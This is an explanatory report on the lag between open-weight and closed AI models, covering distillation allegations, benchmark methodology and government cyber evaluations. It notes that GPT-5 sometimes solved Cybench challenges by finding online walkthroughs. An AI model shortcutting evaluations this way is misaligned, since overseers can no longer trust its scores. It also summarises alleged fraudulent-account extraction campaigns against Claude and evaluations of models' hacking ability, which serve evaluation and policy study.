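Training on 1,000 examples, combined with a technique called budget forcing, raised the number of AIME problems the Qwen model solved from 8 of 30 to 17. Budget forcing accounted for two of the nine additional problems. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software suppressed the stop and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find a mistake. Doing this too many times sent it into loops.

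The comparison with DeepSeek's model is only approximate. DeepSeek started from the plain pretrained version of Qwen2.5-32B, not the Instruct version in the first row. It also averaged 64 attempts per AIME problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues made one.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the large effect of so few examples as a sign that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights, and that fine-tuning only brings it out. The s1 study supports this. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers as correct, so the model probably didn't learn its mathematics from them. It seems to have learned to work longer and to check its work.

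But the examples still had to be good. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 at random, or took the 1,000 longest, their AIME results were much worse. They also leave open whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's results with 800,000.

Distillation passes on some abilities better than others. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test that also requires knowledge of science, it scored 33.8%, against 49.9% for GPT-4o and 25% for random guessing.

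*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 team first used a closed model as its teacher, then made an improved version, s1.1, with reasoning written by R1. After January 2025, anyone who wanted worked reasoning from a strong model could get it from R1, with DeepSeek's permission, instead of from a closed model.

### Allegations of distillation from closed models

In the strict sense, distillation means training a model on the teacher's full set of probabilities for each possible next token, which closed developers do not generally give out. Epoch AI says in a footnote that DeepSeek distilled its small models this way, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on written samples. The difference matters because any paying customer can collect written answers, and American companies say that Chinese companies have done so to train competing models, in breach of the terms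 of use.

The accusation dates back to R1's release in early 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday. In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories to train R1's successor, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes OpenAI as also claiming that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically.

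Eleven days later, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities that Anthropic says it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
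| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in who was responsible, based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

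The White House joined in on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns (Associated Press via PBS, 2026). The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). In it, Kratsios conceded that the resulting models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. He later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model.

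The accused companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the OpenAI memo. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the accusation about Kimi K3 but includes no response from Moonshot.

DeepSeek addressed the earlier charge in the R1 paper. It says it pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of pretraining. This is plausible, since the web contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing by 2024. But the explanation covers pretraining, and the 2026 accusations are mostly about collecting material for post-training. For R1's post-training, the paper describes reasoning examples that came from DeepSeek's own models. Yusuf Mahmood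 told the House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited DeepSeek's paper for its use of external data, but the paper does not describe any such attack.

Others dispute what the accusations mean. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interprets them as the start of a new round of American technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models. Fortune (2026) treats the line between misuse and normal industry practice as an open question. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate" method that laboratories routinely apply to their own models. It objects to using distillation on a competitor's model through false accounts and in breach of the competitor's terms.

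### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published totals, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, but no logs. It did not say when the campaigns began or which released models they helped to train. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls it already supported. The account may still be true. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and publicly naming three firms would be risky if the evidence were poor. But Just Security goes too far when it says it is "now clear" that China's efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone, because its evidence is what American companies have said about their rivals.

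The alleged volumes can be compared with known experiments. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens, using Nathan Lambert's assumption of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. That would have been more than enough to improve a model's post-training, since the 800,000 examples DeepSeek produced with its own models for R1 came to only about 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek is at the centre of the public argument, but it is accused of by far the fewest exchanges, 150,000. On the same assumption, these come to 1.5 billion tokens, about a third of its R1 material. That could still be useful, particularly if Claude was grading answers, and the s1 study shows that a small, well-chosen set can improve a model substantially.

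Some analysts also look for signs of distillation by counting the words and phrases that each model overuses and drawing family trees from the similarities. One such tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how strong this evidence is, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's. Text from one model can also enter another's training data through the open web, as DeepSeek says happened with V3-Base.

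The Decoder makes a more indirect argument that Kimi K3 may have been trained on Claude's answers. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at writing software exploits. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of it. The low score fits that account, but a simpler explanation is that the developer may not yet have worked on that skill. GLM-5.2 was also weak at writing exploits, and Z.AI more than doubled its score with further post-training.

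### Explaining the catch-up

The best open models stayed only a few months behind the frontier even though their developers had much less computing power. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI considers several explanations and asks whether each factor helps the poorer companies more than the richer ones, since a factor that helped both equally would not make up for the difference in computing.

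Copying published or partly published ideas clearly helps laboratories that are behind. Within months of o1's release, several laboratories had produced reasoning models, some with several times less computing power. Epoch AI compares this with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew little more than the outline of the design, but came fairly close to the system's accuracy within seven months. Just knowing that something works can also persuade others to put serious effort into it.

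But copying takes time, since a new training run can last three months, and closed labs like OpenAI can also learn from open work like the R1 paper. MiniMax and Z.AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could just copy.

The role of talent is harder to judge. DeepSeek's researchers did original work, inventing GRPO and a memory-saving design that makes models cheaper to run. A shortage of computing power may also have pushed them towards efficient methods. But Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and notes that richer companies made most of the major discoveries, including reasoning models. It doubts that the poorer companies innovate faster, which seems right, but they only had to be good enough to follow the richer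 ones closely.

Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing explanation, because it helps whoever is behind. It calls the evidence "patchy" and guesses, with low confidence, that distillation could reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, which would narrow the gap without closing it. One of its examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of that model's training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. Another example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from and do only slightly worse on many tests. They also tend to be worse at recalling facts, so a developer who relies on distillation may get a model that looks better on benchmarks than it is in general use.

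Lambert, who has followed the Chinese laboratories closely, gives distillation a smaller role. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he calls it "not a panacea" and predicts that restricting it will not decide the balance between open and closed models. He attributes the Chinese laboratories' progress to abundant talent and enough computing power, and adds that they focus slightly more on benchmark scores. He was surprised that the closed models' lead did not grow, given how much more their developers could spend.

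Part of the answer may be that the tenfold figure exaggerates the difference between individual models. It compares whole budgets, which also cover research experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI finds that the gap in computing used for training has grown but is not dramatic. A lag of a few months is also compatible with a real disadvantage, because if the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, a poorer company can afford to reach it soon after a richer one.

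No study has measured how much distillation helped the open models catch up. The small-model experiments show only that distillation works, and Anthropic's figures, if accurate, show only that some companies tried it on a large scale. To measure its effect, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without a closed model's answers, and publish both results, which the companies accused of distillation have little reason to do.

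Two releases from 2026 show how much developers can improve a model without pretraining a new one. Z.AI states in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score with tools rose less, from 54.7% to 62.5%.

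Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it describes on its Kimi blog as K3 with substantially more computing used for post-training. It ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks at once. It reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, the model scored only about five percentage points higher than K3.

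These results suggest that large-scale reinforcement learning, the part of R1's recipe that DeepSeek published, produced much of the improvement. They do not rule out distillation, because developers would also use a closed model's answers during post-training, and Z.AI did not disclose in its model card where its training examples came from. The weights of GLM-5.2 and K3 were already public, so others with enough computing power and suitable training tasks could have tried the same.

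## The lag measured by public benchmarks and capability indices

Developers choose which closed models to include in the launch table for a new open model. To measure how many months open models lag behind closed ones, an analyst needs scores for many models on one scale and a rule for converting those scores into time. Analysts broadly agree on the rule but use different scales, and their estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten.

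### How to calculate the lag

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model on date $D$, and the model scores $s$ on some test. Let $T(s)$ be the earliest release date of any closed model that scored at least $s$. The lag is then

$$L = D - T(s)$$

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. The lag is therefore 4.3 months on any scale where o1-preview was the first closed model to reach R1's level.

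A small difference in score can change the measured lag a lot, because closed models are released at intervals. In DeepSeek's launch figures, R1 narrowly beat the full version of o1, then about six weeks old, on the 2024 AIME. The lag against o1 alone is therefore zero, but it would have been about six weeks if R1 had solved one problem fewer.

The formula also measures a gap only once an open model has closed it, so it leaves out every level that only closed models have reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by a programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb (2026), gives an example from June 2026. The best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, an average of test scores from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). A closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and nobody could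 know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

Along with the lag at release, analysts often report the distance, which is the number of points between the best open and the best closed model on a given day. If closed models suddenly improve, the distance grows at once, but the lag at release shows the change only when the next open models arrive late.

An analyst can also measure the lag after release day by counting from $T(s)$ to the present. This lag grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out, so its average over all days is higher than its average over release days alone.

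### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

No single test can measure several years of progress, because today's models get nearly full marks on the tests of 2023, and the models of 2023 would get almost nothing on today's. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which Epoch developed with Google DeepMind researchers. According to the blogger datamager, the index applies item response theory to more than 50 benchmarks. Examiners use this theory to compare candidates who took different exams.

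In a common form of the theory, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $d_b$ and a slope $a_b$, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - d_b)}}$$

On Epoch AI's scale, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on that test. A program searches for the capability and difficulty numbers that best fit all the known scores. Two models that took different tests still get comparable numbers if other models took both tests. The first version of GPT-4 has a capability of about 126 on this scale, and GPT-5 has a capability of 150.

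The three-month average lag that Epoch AI published in October 2025 covers the period since January 2023. The more precise figure in its notes is 3.5 months, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points. To calculate the lag, Epoch AI drew one line for the best closed score over time and another for the best open score, then averaged the horizontal distance between them. It counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counts as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

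The lag varied widely around the average. It disappeared for about seven weeks in the summer of 2024, when Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as capable as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lag returned in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This time, for each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

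That standard is generous, and Epoch AI says the average would rise to six months if an open model had to have the higher estimated score. The choice of rule therefore makes a bigger difference than the change from three months to four between the two reports. Unlike the first calculation, the second also counts days when the leading open model aged without being replaced, and its result lies well inside the first one's confidence interval. These figures are weak evidence that open models fell further behind, although Epoch AI calls the newer gap "slightly larger".

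Missing models also affect the measured gap, because the index covers only models with enough public test results. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the gap probably looked too large because gpt-oss-120b and another recent open model had no score yet. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, had no score in the data for the second report either. Epoch AI also says the gap can look too small, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

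### The Artificial Analysis indices

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on about ten tests, which Artificial Analysis replaces as models master them. For the June 2026 series, yaroslavvb used version 4.1 of the index to find the 23 open models (out of 324) that had beaten every earlier open model, then applied the formula to each. The longest lag was 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. The shortest was 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026.

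Those two numbers suggest that the lag shrank by more than three-quarters in 16 months, but the first is doubtful. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, DeepSeek V3 scored well above Claude 3 Opus (132 against 127), and no closed model had reached V3's level before September 2024, which gives a lag of about three and a half months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, rates V3 about level with GPT-4o, which would make the lag seven and a half months. The tests in version 4.1 are hard enough for the models of 2026, so older models get similar, low scores. yaroslavvb warns that version 4.1's ranking is noisy for models from 2023, and the same problem may affect V3.

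Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its hosted service on 23 October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page listed the model as proprietary because its weights were not released until 4 November. The page gave it 55 points on version 4.3 of the index, behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 53. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that no open or soon-to-be-open model had scored so well against the frontier before.

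The gap then changed twice within days, first because of a release and then because of a change of tests. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"; 佘, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis said releasing the weights would cut the gap from 12 points to 3. On 27 October, four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on it and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, so the gap was 12 points again.

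Along with version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index that puts models from different years on one continuous scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used it to calculate lags for several major releases. (Sebastian Raschka writes books and a newsletter about language models.)

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
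| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because no better open model had appeared. K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open model, Ergo, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

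Raschka's dates also help answer the question left open in June. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June and apparently stayed ahead of every open model until K3.1 Pro arrived on 4 November. That lead of nearly five months was longer than the 3.4 months that the backward-looking formula gave in June.

### Public and private tests

In 2026 the people who run WeirdML, a private test in which models write machine-learning code, compared how far open models lagged behind closed ones on public and private tests. They used nine public and eight private benchmarks, with most of the data from Epoch AI's collection. On each benchmark they set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. They dated each lag to the release of the open model that ended it, so thresholds that no open model had yet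 reached could not distort the comparison between years. They counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, even if it appeared at several thresholds, which left about 110 data points.

Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, which included Epoch AI's FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI puzzles. In both groups the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. A separate calculation for Chinese open models gave almost the same results from July 2024 onward, the month Meta released Llama 3.1.

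The researchers list several weaknesses in their work. Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7, which also wrote nearly all the code, judged whether the first model recorded crossing a threshold was plausibly the first to cross it. The researchers sometimes overruled it, always to accept a data point it had rejected. Many of the older scores were reported by the models' developers, including about 70% of those on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only six of the 17 benchmarks had scores from a single independent tester who ran all the models in a comparable way.

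A form of winner's curse also makes the lag look longer than it is. The first model to cross a threshold often had a slightly lucky result. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early by luck.

Hosting may distort results on private tests in particular. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and run the model through a third-party host that promises not to store data. These hosts sometimes misconfigure a model, which lowers its scores in ways that are hard to notice. Closed developers may also have had an advantage on some private tests, because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material and testers have to send ARC-AGI questions to a closed developer's servers to test its model.

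All of these problems would exaggerate the lag on private tests, so eight to ten months may be too high. However, the researchers speculate that the lag on real work is even longer, because developers train on the kinds of task found in benchmarks, both public and private. They found the largest gap on reasoning tests, but all three of those were private, so it is unclear from the data whether the type of task or the secrecy of the questions was responsible.

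Version 5 of the Intelligence Index allows a partial check, because private questions or answers now account for 60% of its weight. One of its private tests is FrontierCode 2.0, which the software company Cognition launched on the same day as the index. Models change the code of real projects, and a change counts only if the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%, and the best open model, from DeepSeek, scored 28%. On the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, higher than every closed model.

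Secret questions don't explain the whole lag. K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam (37% against 68% for the leader) and on a new test of scientific work (34% against 63%). Neither can be part of the private 60% of the index, given the weights that Artificial Analysis publishes for each test. Both were new to the index, which suggests that open models do relatively badly on tests their developers have had little time to prepare for, whether or not the questions are secret.

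### Why the figures differ

| Measure | Models or period | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Capabilities Index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Intelligence Index 4.1, yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Progress Index, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, late 2026 | 2.1 at release, 3.1 on 3 December |
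| Tests of AI agents, Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4.8 and 6 |
| Nine public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 |

Contamination is the simplest explanation for the difference between public and private tests. An inflated score makes $D$ earlier than the open model's ability justifies. Contamination can affect closed models too, so it shortens the measured lag only if it raises open models' scores more. Epoch AI thinks open developers probably put more effort into scoring well on public tests.

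Training towards a test is harder to detect, because the model never has to see a real question. Cloutier and colleagues describe how a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble those in a public benchmark, then use the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Keeping the benchmark questions private makes this harder but does not prevent it. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes sample questions from some of its own private tests, and a developer could model practice tasks on those.

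A model trained in this way may really be better at the tested skill, but the improvement may not extend to other work. Lambert, in Interconnects, says that open developers are very good at keeping up on established benchmarks, but that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Cloutier and colleagues concede that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, which they attribute partly to better software around the model. These are users' impressions rather than measurements, but they agree with the results on new and private tests.

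The measured lag also depends on the tests an index includes and the version of the index used. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis gave more weight to tests with hidden answers, "to prevent gaming", and dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had mastered it. A mastered test makes the lag look smaller, since an open model can match a closed model's score when neither has room to improve. Each new version of an index also rescores old models, so lags from different versions cannot be compared.

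Analysts also disagree about when an open model has caught up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. On their reasoning tests, R1 was still 12 points behind o1, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with its May 2025 update, 8.5 months after the count began in September 2024. Raschka starts from the same month but measures to R1's release, which gives a lag of 130 days, about half as long.

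All these calculations count from the day a closed model became available, but its developer had it earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before Fable 5 came out. A lag counted from the end of training would be several months longer, although open developers also have some delay before release. If closed companies began to hold models back for longer, the published lag would shrink even if open developers worked no faster. Cloutier and colleagues argue that such delays are not new and so do not explain why the lag shrank in their figures.

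### Is the gap narrowing or widening?

By most measures, open models took longest to catch up in 2023 and early 2024. On Epoch AI's index, they took 14 months to match GPT-4, and Cloutier and colleagues found the largest initial difference in scores in that period. Closed models also had a very large lead in Chatbot Arena votes in 2023, according to the investor Tunguz. The exception is yaroslavvb's series, where no lag exceeds 9.8 months, but that series is least reliable for the oldest models.

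Whether the lag has grown or shrunk since R1 depends on the method. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it grew on both public and private tests. Arena votes also suggest that it grew. Tunguz reports that open and closed models stayed level there for nearly a year after R1, before closed models pulled ahead in 2026. Raschka's figures, however, fall from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, and yaroslavvb's shortest lag dates from April 2026. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the 17-benchmark study came out before either Kimi release. But it cannot explain the conflicting results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the shortest lag on the Intelligence Index but narrowed the gap in the 17-benchmark study less than one of its researchers expected.

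Two findings hold across methods. Since January 2025, the best open models have stayed within a year of the frontier on every overall measure here, and usually within about six months on the general indices. They also trail closed models by more on new or private tests than on familiar public ones. The size of that difference is uncertain because the hosting and selection problems could account for some of it.

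The claim that the lag is steadily narrowing is much weaker. Cloutier and colleagues say that the time to catch up has halved with each era and call the pattern "remarkably consistent", but it rests on only three eras. The figure for the third era depends on which closed model they measure from. It is 4.8 months from Claude Opus 4.5, close to half of the previous era's 8.5, but six months from GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests.

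Extrapolating such a trend has already failed once. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used the Artificial Analysis index to predict the day an open model would reach the frontier. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

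## The lag found by government evaluators, including in cybersecurity

Open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, but part of the difference may come from outside hosts setting the models up badly. Two government bodies test open models without relying on the developer's service or scores: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. Their estimates of the lag in 2026 range from four to eight months.

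### How the two institutes test

CAISI ran its July 2026 test of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and followed the developer's recommended settings. It used a version quantized to 8 bits per parameter because Z.AI seems to serve that version to its own customers. To check that neither the quantization nor a set-up mistake had made the model perform worse, CAISI repeated two of the developer's tests, GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME, and reproduced Z.AI's scores.

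CAISI keeps some of its tasks secret, including those in PortBench, a benchmark it built. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. CAISI has also used the "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside companies may have seen. Most of its other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, are public.

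On tasks with many steps, CAISI gives every model the same budget of weighted tokens and the same simple agent program, which lets the model run commands and read the results. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each distinct token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it processes as input, including repeats, adds another 0.02. If a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads a million distinct ones, its total input might reach 20 million tokens because the agent program resends the earlier history at each step. The model would then have used 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens. The limit is one million on PortBench and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking exercises, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified.

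In this line of work, UK AISI tests only cyber ability, using two methods described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first is a set of narrow tasks that each require a particular skill. The institute used 70 of its 96 tasks to allow comparisons with older models. Eighteen of the 70 suit a technically minded beginner, and eight require a specialist with ten or more years of experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

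The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out an entire attack without help. The one it uses most, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Nobody defends the network, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms, so completing the attack shows only that a model could attack a small and poorly protected organisation.

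### From test scores to odds

CAISI combines its results with a simpler version of item response theory than the one behind Epoch AI's index. It treats each task, not each benchmark, as an exam question, and it drops the slope, so that success depends only on the model's capability $\theta_i$ and the task's difficulty $\delta_j$:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

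The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are then $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels when one divides their odds, so the better model has the same advantage in odds on every task, easy or hard. CAISI publishes capability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds. For models with $C_A$ and $C_B$ points,

$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = 10^{(C_A - C_B)/400}$$

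In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are $10^{1.15}$, or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4 Pro's are about 1 to 14, a success rate of about 7%. But on an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro should still succeed about 88% of the time.

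CAISI's three mathematics contests are easy for the best models. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on each, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. CAISI weights its five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equally, so the three contests together count as much as the single hacking test in the cyber domain.

CAISI then compares V4 Pro with earlier American models. It puts the lag at about eight months, because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about that long before. This comparison is between Chinese and American models, not open and closed ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same in 2026, when the strongest open models were Chinese, but they were not in 2025, when CAISI counted OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss as an American model.

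### The 2025 tests

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

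CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and published the model's scores alongside those of the earlier models in December. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
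| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |

K2 Thinking was three points behind GPT-5 on the science questions and slightly ahead of it on one of the mathematics contests. It was seven points behind on SWE-bench Verified and more than 33 behind on Cybench. CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, which is fair for most of the benchmarks. But it more than doubled the scores of R1, from ten months earlier, on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and nearly doubled R1's score on CVE-Bench.

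The best open model on Cybench was gpt-oss, which beat Claude Opus 4, a closed model. Reading CAISI's comparison of countries as a comparison of open and closed models would therefore overstate the gap on that test.

Cybench is public, so models can find answers or walkthroughs online. CAISI checked records of the runs and identified three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge this way, and one for o3. It found none for the two versions of R1 it checked. This can explain only a little of GPT-5's lead, because the benchmark has 40 tasks and three of them are worth at most 7.5 percentage points.

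### Overall capability in 2026

After V4 Pro, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June 2026. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, so the lag was about six months. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding, but measured it at 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 had scored.

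The lag therefore appears to have fallen from eight months to six in under two months, but the individual scores hardly show it. On the seven tests outside cyber that CAISI reported for both open models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were never much more than two points apart, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on two of them, including PortBench. GLM-5.2 had a clearer lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with 39% against 32%, although CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's figure from a sample of the tasks. (Small differences near 100% can mean large differences in odds, so the mathematics contests may have contributed too.)

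For the July scores, CAISI had also dropped the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a newer test of writing software exploits. The two lags are not directly comparable and are poor evidence that open models were catching up quickly.
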